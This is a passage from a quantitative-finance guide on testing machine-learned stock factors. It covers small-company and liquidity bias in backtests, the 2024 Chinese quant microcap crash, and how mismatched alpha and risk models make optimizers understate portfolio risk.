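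$$\sqrt{0.0423^2+0.010^2}\approx 0.0435.$$

A fund that wants the small-company bet can get nearly all of it with two columns of data. The learned factor is worth using only if the last 0.001 justifies the cost and the model risk, or if the residual is valuable to a fund that doesn't want the bet.

An exposure is intended only if someone chose it before seeing the result, however high its return. When recording a factor's predicted direction before the backtest, the manager can also write down the exposures it should have and a range for each, such as a size coefficient between −0.3 and −0.6, and then run both regressions. An exposure outside its range needs an explanation even if it made money. The range should also account for the fund's other signals. Ciliberti and colleagues found that the average US mutual fund already leans strongly toward small companies, so adding a factor that leans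 modestly the same way may tilt the whole portfolio more than anyone intended.

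## Testing for small companies, thin trading and volume

A score regression shows how far a factor leans toward small and thinly traded companies, but not how much of the backtested profit comes from shares the fund could never have bought in the amounts it needs. To measure that, the manager has to rerun the backtest with different stocks, different weights and realistic costs. Learned factors need this check more than hand-written ones, because the usual way of training a model pulls it toward these shares.

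### Why training favors small companies

As Avramov (2021), in *Machine Learning and the Cross Section of Asset Returns*, writes it, the basic training objective is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_{i,t+1}-f(x_{i,t};\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

where $r_{i,t+1}$ is the return of stock $i$ in the next month and $f$ is the model's forecast from the stock's characteristics $x$. Every stock counts the same, whether the company is worth $20 million or $2 trillion. Researchers usually define a microcap as a company whose market value is below the 20th percentile of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and most microcaps are listed elsewhere. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, in the *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, count 5,255 US stocks in an average month of 2017, and 39% of them were microcaps. In 1987 the share was 64%.

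Squaring the errors further increases small companies' influence on the model, because their returns are usually more volatile. If a small stock has a monthly volatility of 18% and a large one 7%, the small one adds about 6.6 times as much to the sum of squared errors. Training on ranks instead of raw returns removes this effect, but small companies still dominate because there are more of them.

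A search that rewards portfolio returns favors small companies for another reason. If scores and returns are roughly normal, the gap in return between the top and bottom tenths of stocks is about

$$3.5 \times IC \times \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of returns across stocks. With an IC of 0.03, the gap is 1.9% a month among stocks with a $\sigma$ of 18% and 0.7% among stocks with a $\sigma$ of 7%. The forecasts are equally good in both groups, but the backtest looks far better in the first. The IC and the return can even move in opposite directions. In *Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction* (2020), an ordinary deep network's IC improved when the test left out microcaps, while the return gap fell to 1.69% a month and the Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.69.

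Some of the apparent predictability in small stocks comes from how prices are recorded. Suppose buyers bid $0.98 for a share and sellers ask $1.02. If the last trade of the month happens at the bid, the database records $0.98. The next month's last trade is equally likely to be at either price, so its average is $1.00, and the stock seems to gain about 2% on average although its value hasn't changed. A model can learn to buy such apparent losers, but a real buyer would have paid $1.02. Stale prices have a similar effect. If a stock last trades at 11 a.m. and the market rises in the afternoon, the rise doesn't show up in the stock's recorded price until the next day's close. The model can predict this delayed rise, but nobody will sell at the old price.

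The training objective also leaves out trading costs, so a predicted gain of 1% counts the same whether the round trip costs 0.1% or 2%.

### How much profit disappears without them

Avramov and colleagues tested a neural network with three hidden layers, following a well-known design by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. Each month from 1987 to 2017, they bought the tenth of US stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. The table shows the average monthly return before costs and what was left after adjusting for six standard factors (market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum).

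| Stocks | Equal-weighted | After six factors | Value-weighted | After six factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% | 1.58% | 0.99% |
| Without microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% | 1.04% | 0.35% |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% | 1.06% | 0.51% |
| Rated, without downgrades | 0.67% | −0.03% | 0.79% | 0.30% |

Leaving out microcaps halved the equal-weighted return and removed most of the part that the six factors didn't explain. About two-thirds of the drop came from the long side, so most of the lost profit had come from buying microcaps rather than shorting them.

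Value weighting, which weights each stock in proportion to its market value, did not remove the exposure to small companies. The weights apply only within each tenth of stocks, so if nearly all the stocks in the top tenth are small, the portfolio still consists mostly of small companies. In a regression with the six factors and market conditions, the value-weighted portfolio had a loading of about 0.53 on the size factor. The loading was 0.5 to 0.6 higher after months in which the whole market was hard to trade, which is when a fund would least want to own these shares.

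The last row of the table shows where the profit came from, but it isn't a fair estimate of what the model could earn. To remove distressed companies, the researchers excluded every observation from a year before a credit downgrade to a year after it. No fund could have done this, because nobody knows of a downgrade a year in advance. Most of the drop also came from the short side, where the average return of the lowest-scoring tenth rose from 0.06% to 1.10%. The network had correctly predicted that these companies would do badly, and the filter removed those correct predictions. Shorting such companies may still be too expensive, and the table doesn't include borrowing fees.

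An ordinary linear regression on the same data had the same problem as the neural networks, earning 1.22% a month with equal weights and only 0.08% with value weights. In the main paper, *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2019), Avramov and colleagues conclude that deep-learning signals make their profits in stocks that are hard to arbitrage, but remain profitable in long positions and in recent years.

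Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Returns with Machine Learning across Horizons, Firm Size, and Time*, studied company size, forecast horizon and period together. They trained eight models on 153 characteristics of US stocks from 1972 to 2020 and formed long-short portfolios from the top and bottom fifths. CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting* and Alpha Architect's *Can Machine Learning Improve Factor Returns?* give the ranges across models, before trading costs.

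| Forecasts | Abnormal return per year |
|---|---|
| Monthly, all companies | 10.2% to 19.2% |
| Yearly, all companies | 4.1% to 9.8% |
| Monthly, small companies | 18.9% to 31.1% |
| Monthly, large companies | 3.5% to 9.1% |
| Yearly, large companies, 2001–2020 | −3.7% to −0.4% |

The monthly models relied heavily on short-term reversal and the number of days without trading, inputs one would expect to pick up stale prices and price jumps between bid and ask. The yearly models relied more on valuation, profitability and investment.

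The last row covers about 90% of the US market by value, but it combines the least favorable horizon, company size and period. Average returns in that setting were often still positive, according to the paper as quoted in Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies*, but the models added nothing to the popular factor strategies. A fund that makes monthly forecasts for large companies is in a better position, though it has to pay for more trading.

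### From an academic backtest to a realistic one

In a 2025 study of US stocks from 1963 to 2021, Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz made the assumptions of a typical study stricter step by step. They compared a linear model with a neural network, each using either 6 or 94 characteristics. The table shows returns for the neural network with all 94, taken from Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* and Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*.

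| Setting | Microcaps | Characteristics | Trading costs | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Included | All 94 from the start | Ignored | 3.63% |
| Intermediate | Excluded | Each only once publicly known | Ignored | about 1.45% |
| Realistic | Excluded | Each only once publicly known | Included | 0.79% |

The first step combines two changes, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to microcaps. But the results for single inputs suggest that microcaps contributed. Using market value as an input added 0.48 percentage points a month in the standard setting but lowered returns when microcaps were excluded. Short-term reversal added 0.41 points in the standard setting and 0.03 when costs were included. Momentum and the variability of a stock's turnover stayed useful throughout.

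In the realistic setting, the program also took the cost of each trade into account before making it. This cut turnover by 25% to 40% and costs by 66% to 72%, so the trades it avoided must have been more expensive than average. The time needed to trade the least liquid positions fell by more than 75%. For a fund that can't sell short, the best version beat the market by only 0.27% a month.

### A study that finds profits after costs

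Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, seem to contradict all this. They report net returns of up to 1.42% a month from 2005 to 2021. They trained nine models on up to 320 published signals, used each signal only after its publication, and subtracted trading costs based on measured bid-ask spreads.

The results are closer than they look. Azevedo and colleagues start from value-weighted portfolios and use only NYSE companies to set the boundaries between the ten groups, which already limits the role of microcaps. Their best model earned 1.63% before costs, and the comparable figure from Avramov and colleagues, for value-weighted portfolios of all stocks, is 1.58%. The other studies mostly measure their large drops from equal-weighted portfolios.

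Trading costs explain another part of the difference. Spreads narrowed after US exchanges began quoting prices in cents in 2001, and in this study trading cost only about 0.2% to 0.3% a month. But the spread doesn't include the price move that a large order causes, so the 1.42% applies to a fund small enough not to move prices.

The 1.42% also comes from the best of nine models, and a manager in 2005 couldn't have known which one to choose. In a later version of the paper, Azevedo and colleagues put the best at 1.39% and the range at 0.2% to 1.4%, and most of the strategies had a lower Sharpe ratio than the stock market. The best model was a long short-term memory network, which processes data as a sequence and can retain information from earlier months. Much of its lead came from avoiding the heavy losses that hit most of the other models in 2009, during the financial crisis. On average,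 using only published signals lowered the monthly return by 0.46 percentage points, starting in 2005 instead of 2000 lowered it by 0.34, and trading costs lowered it by 0.23.

Still, this model is good evidence that a learned signal doesn't have to depend on tiny companies. When the researchers sorted stocks by size, its returns were not concentrated in microcaps. It gave most weight to earnings announcements and accounting data and little to recent price trends. Excluding the smallest companies didn't help the nine strategies, though, because on average it reduced gross returns by more than it saved in costs.

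### A sequence of tests

The manager can begin by comparing equal-weighted with value-weighted returns, which requires no new model. *StockGPT* (2024), a model that predicts the next day's return from past returns, earned 119% a year with equal weights and 27% with value weights, even though it excluded the smallest tenth of stocks. In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), tree ensembles trained on more than 18,000 accounting signals earned 0.95% a month with equal weights and 0.40% with value weights. A gap of this size means much of the profit came from smaller companies. A small gap is less informative, because a few very large companies can dominate a value-weighted portfolio, as *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) warns. Capping each company's weight and repeating the comparison corrects for this.

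Next, the manager drops the smallest stocks. The equal-weighted strategy in *When Price Charts Rhyme* earned 85% a year with all stocks and 36% without the smallest 20%. The manager should state how the cutoff is defined, because dropping companies below the 20th percentile of the NYSE would have removed 39% of US stocks in 2017, not 20%. The cutoff must also use market values from before each trade, since a filter based on today's values would remove the companies that later collapsed.

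The original model was trained on the stocks that the manager has just dropped, so the next test is to retrain it without them. When Avramov and colleagues did this, the equal-weighted return outside microcaps rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month, and the part that the six factors didn't explain rose from 0.35% to 0.66%. The original network had evidently used some of its capacity on patterns that hold only in microcaps. Another option is to weight the training errors by market value. The researchers tested this once, and the value-weighted return without microcaps was 0.70% instead of 1.04%. But they also changed what the network was predicting, so the test doesn't show whether the weighting helps.

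A company can be large enough to pass a size filter and still trade too little, so the manager should also rerun the test by volume. One way is to sort 500 stocks into five groups by their median dollar volume over the past 60 days, rank the scores within each group, and form a long-short portfolio in each. Suppose the monthly returns, from the most thinly traded group to the most heavily traded, are 2.4%, 0.9%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The average is 0.8%, but 60% of it comes from the first group, and a fund that can trade only the last three would earn 0.23% a month. The volume must be measured before the scoring date, because stocks trade heavily when their prices jump. Each group has only 100 stocks, so its return is noisier than the overall result, and a single odd group may be due to chance.

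Costs come last, and the manager should charge them to the portfolio that survived the earlier tests. Under the worst-case assumption in *StockGPT*, the strategy replaces all its holdings every day. It then trades four times its capital daily, and at 0.05% per trade the return falls from 119% to 69%. The same arithmetic gives a break-even cost of

$$\frac{119\%}{4\times 252}\approx 0.12\%$$

per trade, a figure that the manager can compare with actual spreads in the stocks concerned. A share with a bid of $0.98 and an ask of $1.02 costs 2% per trade.

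Studies often run these tests one at a time, but a strategy that passes each one can still fail when they are combined. *When Price Charts Rhyme* reports an annual return of 36% before costs without the smallest stocks and, separately, 55% for all stocks after costs of 0.1% to 0.2% per trade. Those costs reduced the return by 30 percentage points. If the version without the smallest stocks traded about as much, its return after costs would be only around 6% a year, or somewhat more because large stocks are cheaper to trade.

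### Three ways to depend on volume

In the
 statement "the factor depends on volume", "volume" can mean dollar volume, turnover or abnormal volume. Turnover is dollar volume divided by market value, and abnormal volume is today's volume divided by the stock's recent average. In this invented example, each measure singles out a different stock.

| Stock | Market value | Usual daily volume | Today's volume | Usual turnover | Abnormal volume |
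|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | $400 million | $2 million | $8 million | 0.5% | 4.0 |
| Gum | $400 million | $8 million | $8 million | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Hazel | $40 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 0.5% | 1.0 |

Hazel stands out for its dollar volume, the measure that matters most for how much a fund can buy. Gum stands out for its turnover, and Fir for its abnormal volume, probably because something happened today. A factor that favors stocks with high abnormal volume may, on average, favor neither liquid nor illiquid stocks.

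A regression can separate the three, but it can't include the logarithms of all of turnover, dollar volume and market value, because log turnover equals log dollar volume minus log market value. Size, turnover and abnormal volume work well together.

If the manager can run the model, changing its inputs gives a more direct answer. Multiplying a stock's entire volume history by ten leaves abnormal volume unchanged, so a score that uses volume only in this form won't move. If the score does move, the manager also multiplies the number of shares outstanding by ten, which restores turnover to its original value. If the score then returns to where it started, it depends on turnover. Increasing the number of shares also raises market value, so if the model uses market value directly, the manager has to hold that input fixed. Multiplying only today's volume tests for abnormal volume.

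Many models also use the economist Yakov Amihud's measure of illiquidity, which Avramov and colleagues define for a month with $D$ trading days as

$$\text{ILLIQ}=\frac{10^6}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|R_d|}{\text{VOLD}_d},$$

where $R_d$ is the day's return and $\text{VOLD}_d$ its dollar volume. If Fir moves 2% on a day with $2 million of trading, that day's value is 0.01, or a price move of 1% per million dollars. Hazel's value for the same move is a hundredth of that. The name suggests a measure of price impact, but differences in dollar volume between companies are so large that they largely determine the ranking.

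### How long an exit takes

Abnormal volume can mislead a fund about how much it can hold. Suppose the fund buys Fir while $8 million a day is changing hands. If it limits itself to 10% of volume so as not to move the price much, it can build a $3 million position in four days. Then trading returns to the usual $2 million. With $Q$ for the position, $V$ for daily volume and $p$ for the fund's share of it, selling takes

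$$T=\frac{Q}{pV}=\frac{\$3\text{ million}}{0.10\times\$2\text{ million}}=15\text{ trading days},$$

or three weeks. If Fir's price moves by 3% on a typical day and the fund sells equal numbers of shares each day, the standard deviation of the sale proceeds is about 7%, or $210,000. That is before any effect of the fund's own selling. To be able to leave within five days, the fund would have to hold no more than $1 million.

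The formula assumes that volume stays constant and that nobody else is selling. If volume halves in a crisis, the exit takes 30 days instead of 15. If four other funds with similar models each hold $3 million and also sell at 10% of volume, the five together account for half of all trading, and the price will probably fall well before day 15.

A fund can grow too large to sell its holdings quickly. Zhang (2023), in *“画线派”基金面临规模难题*, described a Chinese mutual fund, run by people rather than a model, that grew from 90 million yuan to 12.3 billion in 2021 after a run of steady gains. Some of its largest holdings traded only tens of millions of yuan a day. At the end of 2022 the fund still had about 11 billion yuan. If it held 2% of its assets in a stock that traded 50 million yuan a day, selling that position at 10% of daily volume would take 44 trading days.

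### China in February 2024

Many of China's quantitative funds had to sell their shares in small companies at the same time in early 2024. An index of the country's 400 smallest listed companies fell 31% in the first five trading days of February, and many quantitative products lost more than 15% in a week, according to Qatar Tribune's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to calm investors amid losses*. Quantitative funds that invested in large companies largely avoided these losses. Advisor Perspectives' *China Quants Making Big-Cap Bets Weather Stock Turmoil* (2024) reported that a model portfolio of long and short bets on large Chinese stocks had gained about 11% for the year by the end of February. This suggests that the losses came from the bet on small companies rather than from the use of models as such.

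In June 2023, Zhu (2023) reported in the *China Securities Journal* article *超额收益新“蓝海” 私募量化转战中小盘策略* that more and more quantitative funds were moving into small companies because strategies for the larger indexes had become crowded. Funds built to beat the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies, had done so by 13.6% in 2021, 9.6% in 2022 and 3.7% in the first half of 2023. The move into small companies was profitable at first, with the microcap index up 37% for the year by the end of October, according to DT Next's *Micro stocks shine in China's flagging share market*.

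The exposure was also measurable before the crash. MSCI's *Micro-Cap Crowding and Liquidity Crunch in China Quant Funds* (2024) came out afterward but used earlier data. It found that in June 2023, small companies were already the largest active exposure of the quantitative mutual funds that later did worst. MSCI's score for crowding in the smallest stocks reached a five-year high near the end of 2023. Days before the worst losses, Wang and Zhu reported in *宏观研判偏积极 私募配置首选权益资产* (January 29, 2024) that the microcap index had dropped 8% since New Year and that its stocks carried a marked liquidity risk.

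So the funds had information about their tilt, but they seem to have underestimated what would happen if everyone sold. Ziang Fang of Man Group described the sequence in a note covered by Bloomberg's *Man Group Says China Stock Rout Mirrors 2007 US Quant Meltdown*. Funds had bought shares in small companies and sold index futures short as a hedge, sometimes with leverage above 3:1. When the market fell, issuers of certain derivatives had to sell futures to protect themselves, which made the hedge much more expensive. State-backed funds then bought shares in large and mid-sized companies to support the market, and other investors bought them too. The funds that owned small companies were now losing money on them, while their short futures positions gained little or also lost money. They closed both sides, which pushed small companies' shares down further.

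For several days the smallest stocks trailed the largest by more than 10%. At a leverage of 3:1, a fund whose stocks trail its hedge by 10% loses 30% of its capital. Fang called the gap a 10-sigma (ten standard deviation) move. Such a move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so the risk estimates behind that figure were wrong. They probably came from a period when nobody had to sell in a hurry.

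In MSCI's regression, small-company exposure accounts for only about 30% of the worst mutual funds' losses. A standard size factor measures how small companies normally perform relative to large ones, and it probably misses much of the extra loss when many owners sell the same few hundred stocks at once. A manager who multiplies a portfolio's size exposure by the size factor's return in a bad month will therefore underestimate the loss in such a crash.

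It is less clear how much of the tilt came from machine learning. Zhu's report shows that many funds chose small companies deliberately. But Hedgeweek's *China quants lose ground as market shifts challenge models* explained that models combining many favorable traits often ended up concentrated in small companies, and that funds accepted the deviation from their benchmarks. Liangdao, a quantitative manager, told its investors that AI-driven models had helped create the boom and bust. Baiont Quant, which said that AI developed all its strategies, had record losses despite what it called limited exposure to microcaps.

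The funds also responded differently. High-Flyer said its strategy needed improving and it had tightened its risk management. Baiont said its alerts and stop-loss orders had gone off, but maintained that its strategy was still effective. Liangdao adopted a system meant to identify risks earlier. Many funds moved their portfolios closer to the indexes they were supposed to beat, which, according to Hedgeweek, added to the rush out of small companies. This also cost anyone who sold near the bottom, since the CSI 1000 index of smaller companies had risen 18% from its February 5 close by the time of Fang's note.

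Regulators concentrated on leverage and the speed of selling. Caixin's *Securities Watchdog Tells Quant Funds to Downsize Popular Strategy* (2024) reported that on February 28 the China Securities Regulatory Commission promised to shrink a type of leveraged swap popular with these funds. The exchanges had already barred one large firm, Ningbo Lingjun, from trading for three days. The firm sold 1.372 billion yuan of shares in Shenzhen in the first 42 seconds of trading on February 19, according to the exchange's statement in Mondo Visione's *Shenzhen Stock Exchange Restricts Ningbo Lingjun's Trading* (2024). This sale came two weeks after the worst of the microcap crash, so it can't have caused the crash.

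The losses continued after February. Quantitative funds trading mainland shares lost an average of 8.6% in the first half of 2024, and those tracking the CSI 1000 lost 14%, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese quants see heavy losses amid regulatory crackdown*. In a March 2026 selloff, a microcap index fell 6.4% while the Shanghai Composite fell 3.6%. Caixin's *Did Quant Funds Amplify China's Market Rout* (2026) described a renewed debate over whether quantitative funds had driven the selling or only followed it.

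## Checking whether the signal concentrates the portfolio

A signal with modest exposures can still produce a portfolio that amounts to one bet. The optimizer takes the largest positions where its risk model forecasts little risk, and a machine-learned signal may rely on patterns for which the risk model has no factor. A fund may also combine twenty signals that are all versions of one idea, or own the same stocks as many other funds, as many did with small Chinese companies in 2024.

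### How an optimizer enlarges a bet missing from its risk model

Suppose a learned factor's scores for 500 stocks are the sum of two patterns, $s = x + z$. The first, $x$, is company size, which the risk model includes. The second, $z$, is a pattern the risk model lacks, such as how much a company earns from data center construction. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across stocks, and the two are uncorrelated. They have equal weight in the score, so they look equally promising.

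According to the risk model, size has a volatility of 4% per unit of exposure and each stock has a specific volatility of 30%:

$$\Sigma = 0.04^2\,xx^\top + 0.30^2\,I.$$

Without constraints, the optimizer's solution is $w = \Sigma^{-1}s/\lambda$. Because $x^\top x = 500$ and $x^\top z = 0$,

$$\Sigma x = (0.04^2\times 500 + 0.30^2)\,x = 0.89\,x, \qquad \Sigma z = 0.09\,z,$$

and therefore

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{x}{0.89}+\frac{z}{0.09}\right).$$

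The portfolio has 9.9 times as much exposure to the data-center pattern as to size (0.89 versus 0.09) because stock-specific risks mostly cancel across 500 stocks. One unit of exposure to $z$ therefore appears to add only 1.3% volatility, compared with 4.2% for one unit of size.

Now suppose companies that earn money from data centers do move together, with a common volatility of 3% per unit of exposure. The true risk then includes an extra term, $0.03^2\,zz^\top$. The forecast variance of the portfolio is

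$$w^\top\Sigma w = \frac{500}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac{1}{0.89}+\frac{1}{0.09}\right) = \frac{500}{\lambda^2}\times 12.23,$$

and the missing part is

$$0.03^2\,(z^\top w)^2 = \frac{500}{\lambda^2}\times 55.56.$$

The true volatility is $\sqrt{(12.23+55.56)/12.23}$, or about 2.35 times the forecast. A fund that aimed for 5% would get 11.8%.

The error grows with the number of stocks, because specific risk looks easier to diversify in a larger universe. The true volatility would be 1.3 times the forecast with 100 stocks and 4.5 times the forecast with 2,000.

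Neutralization doesn't help here. If the manager first removes size from the score, only $z$ remains, and the true volatility is $\sqrt{0.54/0.09} = 2.45$ times the forecast. The risk model forecasts no common risk for a score that is neutral to all of its factors.

With a complete risk model, the optimizer would hold 0.89/0.54, or 1.65 times, as much of $z$ as of size. If the scores are accurate forecasts, the portfolio based on the incomplete model earns 14% less per unit of true risk than the one based on the complete model. That shortfall matters, but the greater danger is that the fund's true risk is more than twice the incomplete model's estimate.

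### Misalignment in practice

The literature calls this problem misalignment between the alpha model, which produces the scores, and the risk model. *Do Risk Factors Eat Alphas?* (Lee and Stefek, 2008) showed that it can arise when the two models define the same idea differently. *Factor Misalignment and Portfolio Construction* (Menchero, 2016) repeats their example, in which the score is momentum over 12 months, skipping the most recent month, while the risk model's momentum factor covers the latest 12 months. The optimizer therefore buys a lot of the stocks that did well 13 months ago, because that return raises their scores without adding factor risk. It underweights stocks that did well last month, because that return adds factor risk without raising their scores. The portfolio then has the momentum the manager wanted, plus an unintended bet on returns in those two months.

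Saxena and Stubbs (2012), in *An Empirical Case Study of Factor Alignment Problems Using the USER Model*, measured the effect on US stocks from 1999 to 2009. Their scores came from a published model with ten variables, including several ratios of company fundamentals to price. The simulated portfolios were long-only, with limits on trading, single positions and industries. The target active risk (the volatility of the return relative to the benchmark) was 3.0%, but the realized figure was 4.11%. The risk model included a value factor based on the ratio of book value to price, but its accounting adjustments differed from those in the scores. That difference was enough to give the portfolio three to four times as much exposure to the part of book-to-price that the risk model didn't explain as to the part it did.

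Researchers measure such errors with the bias statistic. They divide each period's return by that period's volatility forecast and take the standard deviation of the results. A value of 1 means the forecasts were right on average, and with $T$ periods the 95% interval is roughly $1\pm\sqrt{2/T}$. The portfolios in the 2012 study had a value of 1.37. With 60 daily returns, the interval is about 0.82 to 1.18, so an error as large as the 2.35 in the 500-stock example would show up within weeks if the hidden risk was active during that time.

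The risk model may be fine for most purposes. In *Augmented Risk Models to Mitigate Factor Alignment Problems* (2015), Saxena and Stubbs cite earlier work in which the same kind of model gave unbiased forecasts for random portfolios. But an optimizer selects positions with low forecast risk, and some of those forecasts are low only because the model omits a source of risk.

Limits on the portfolio can hide risk too. When a trading limit stops the fund from selling old positions, the fund holds the portfolio that an unconstrained optimizer would have chosen for different scores, $\tilde s = \lambda\Sigma w$, called the implied alpha. The implied alpha can include directions that are in neither the original scores nor the risk model. In the 2012 study, the trading limit alone accounted for about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points of hidden risk. *Constraints in Quantitative Strategies* (Handley,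 2014) summarizes related research in which standard constraints made realized active risk 1.3 to 1.4 times the forecast.

A manager can test for hidden common risk before trading. This involves regressing the scores on all the exposures in the risk model, then adding the residual as one more factor when regressing each day's stock returns on those exposures. If the residual carries only stock-specific risk, its daily coefficient should be significant at the 10% level on about a tenth of the days. In the 500-stock example, it would be significant on about half. In Saxena and Stubbs's 2015 study, which used a simple mix of value and momentum, the residual was significant in 40% of periods, compared with 20% to 30% for the median factor in the risk model.

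This test matters especially for learned factors because known styles usually explain little of their scores. In the networks that Chen and colleagues tested, styles explained only about a fifth of the variance. A commercial risk model would explain more because it also has industry factors, but most of the score would probably remain unexplained. The optimizer takes its largest positions on this unexplained part, which may also be the valuable part.

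### Whether to add the missing factor

The most direct remedy is to put the residual into the risk model. The new risk model is $\Sigma+\nu\,yy^\top$, where $y$ is the residual rescaled to length 1 and $\nu$ is the residual's estimated variance. Saxena and Stubbs tried a version of this with 12 sets of scores, using the residual of the implied alpha. Before the change, the bias statistic was above the 95% interval for 10 of the 12. Afterward it was above the interval for only two, at 1.22 and 1.18. Saxena and Stubbs count only the first as a failure, but their interval ends at 1.13. At the same realized risk, the yearly return rose in nine cases, by up to 0.75 percentage points, and was practically unchanged in the other three.

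*Refining Portfolio Construction When Alphas and Risk Factors Are Misaligned* (2009) proposes instead to leave the risk model unchanged and add a penalty on the residual to the optimizer's objective. If the penalty is on the square of the portfolio's exposure to the residual, the two remedies are mathematically the same.

A fund can also build its own risk model around the factors it bets on. *Risk Modelling in Optimized Factor Portfolios* (2026), from the investment firm SEI, compares two risk forecasts for one portfolio of cheap US stocks at the end of 2019. A purchased risk model forecast active risk of 1.25%, with 45% of the variance coming from common factors. When SEI replaced some of the model's styles with the ones it uses to select stocks, the forecast for the same holdings rose to 1.77%, with 75% of the variance coming from common factors. In a simulation from 1996 to 2023, optimizing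 with the customized model lowered realized active risk from 4.2% to 3.7% with about the same return.

These remedies require a good guess about the missing factor. Statistical risk models don't, because they use principal component analysis to find groups of stocks that have moved together, whatever the reason. SEI found that such a model forecast the risk of a momentum portfolio more accurately than its customized model did. But when Saxena and Stubbs repeated their 2012 experiment with a statistical risk model, the model underestimated risk in much the same way. Statistical models also can't detect a common movement until it has gone on for a while.

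Menchero questions whether adding the factor improves portfolios. In simulations based on a commercial risk model for US stocks, Menchero treated each of the model's 12 styles in turn as the manager's signal. The table shows the optimized portfolio's information ratio as a share of the best possible ratio, using 200 periods of data.

| | Signal in the risk model | Signal left out |
|---|---|---|
| Signal has common risk | 0.86 | 0.83 |
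| Signal has only stock-specific risk | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The first row excludes market beta, for which leaving the signal out was far worse (0.53 instead of 0.84). For the other styles, adding a signal that belonged in the model helped only a little, while adding one that didn't did much more harm. The harm came from chance correlations between the new factor and the others, which the optimizer used for hedges that only added risk. More data reduced this problem. On actual returns from 1998 to 2013, leaving the factor out raised volatility by an average of 11% for the same exposure to the signal, or by 4% if the fund could not sell short. *Alpha-Risk Factor Misalignment*, an MSCI paper, likewise found that correcting the misalignment improved the information ratio only slightly, and in just over half of the cases.

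The two sides partly address different questions. Menchero measures return per unit of risk, which suffers only moderately when the risk model is incomplete, as in the 500-stock example. Saxena and Stubbs also ask whether the risk forecast is accurate, and Menchero accepts that a risk model with a factor deleted may greatly underestimate volatility. A manager can include the residual in the risk report, where a mistake does little harm, even if the optimizer leaves it out.

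Many managers lower the target instead. In the 2012 study, aiming for 2.1% would have produced the desired 3.0%. Lowering the target corrects the size of the portfolio but not its composition, so the unwanted bet remains the largest.

### How many bets a set of signals contains

A fund that trades twenty learned factors seems well diversified. Suppose each factor's portfolio has the same volatility $\sigma$, and any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

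$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N^2}\bigl(N+N(N-1)r\bigr)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}.$$

For independent factors it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The effective number of signals is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

With 20 signals and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding 20 more signals of the same kind would raise it to only 1.95, and it would stay below $1/r$, which is 2, however many were added.

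The same formula applies to prediction if $r$ is the correlation between scores. Twenty signals with an IC of 0.01 each would have a combined IC of about 0.045 if they were independent, but only 0.014 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5.

The correlation between signals can rise in a selloff. If it is 0.1 in normal times, the effective number of the 20 signals is 6.9. If it rises to 0.5, the volatility of the combined portfolio nearly doubles, even if no single signal has become more volatile. The manager should therefore calculate the effective number separately for calm and turbulent periods. It also helps to use the returns of the factors' portfolios as well as the scores, since factors with nearly unrelated scores, like R&D-Agent's in FactorBench, can still have correlated returns.

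Acadian, a quantitative investment firm, uses a different formula for its own signals. It squares the eigenvalues $\ell_k$ of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the signals' variation lies in each independent direction:

$$N_{\text{eig}}=\frac{(\sum_k \ell_k)^2}{\sum_k \ell_k^2}.$$

When all the correlations equal $r$, the eigenvalue formula reduces to $N/(1+(N-1)r^2)$, which gives 3.5 for the same 20 signals instead of 1.9. The formula measures how varied the pool is, including variation that cancels when a fund averages the signals, so 1.9 is the relevant number for the risk of an equal mix.

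A fund can also limit how similar a new model is to its existing ones. US regulators say a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma secretly weakened such a limit.

### Shares of risk, bets, names and sectors

A manager who wants to know what the final portfolio depends on can start with the shares of risk by factor. With $b_k$ for the portfolio's exposure to factor $k$ and $F$ for the covariance matrix of the factors' returns, the share of factor $k$ is

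$$p_k=\frac{b_k\,(Fb)_k}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

The rest is specific risk. Stock $i$ contributes a fraction $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/(w^\top\Sigma w)$ of the portfolio variance, and the factor and stock fractions together add up to 1. A factor's fraction can be negative if it hedges another factor.

The effective number of bets summarizes the shares of risk, $p$, in one figure, $1/\sum p^2$, taken over all factors and all stocks. Ten equal bets give 10, and a portfolio with 90% of its risk in one bet gives at most about 1.2. The calculation makes sense only for uncorrelated bets, so the manager first has to replace any correlated factors with uncorrelated combinations of them.

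Both measures rely on the risk model. The table shows them for the 500-stock portfolio, assuming the patterns follow a normal distribution.

| | Incomplete risk model | Hidden pattern included |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Share of variance from size | 8% | 1% |
| Share from the data-center pattern | | 82% |
| Share from specific risk | 92% | 17% |
| Effective number of bets | 84 | 1.5 |

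A portfolio with the figures in the first column would look exceptionally diversified in a report. Managers usually like a high share of specific risk because it suggests skill at picking individual stocks. For a learned factor, it may instead mean the risk model doesn't capture the factor's main bet, so the manager should compare the figures from two or more risk models.

The weights of the largest names and sectors don't depend on a risk model. The manager should look at the ten largest long and short positions, the net and total positions in each sector, and the effective number of holdings,

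$$\frac{(\sum_i |w_i|)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

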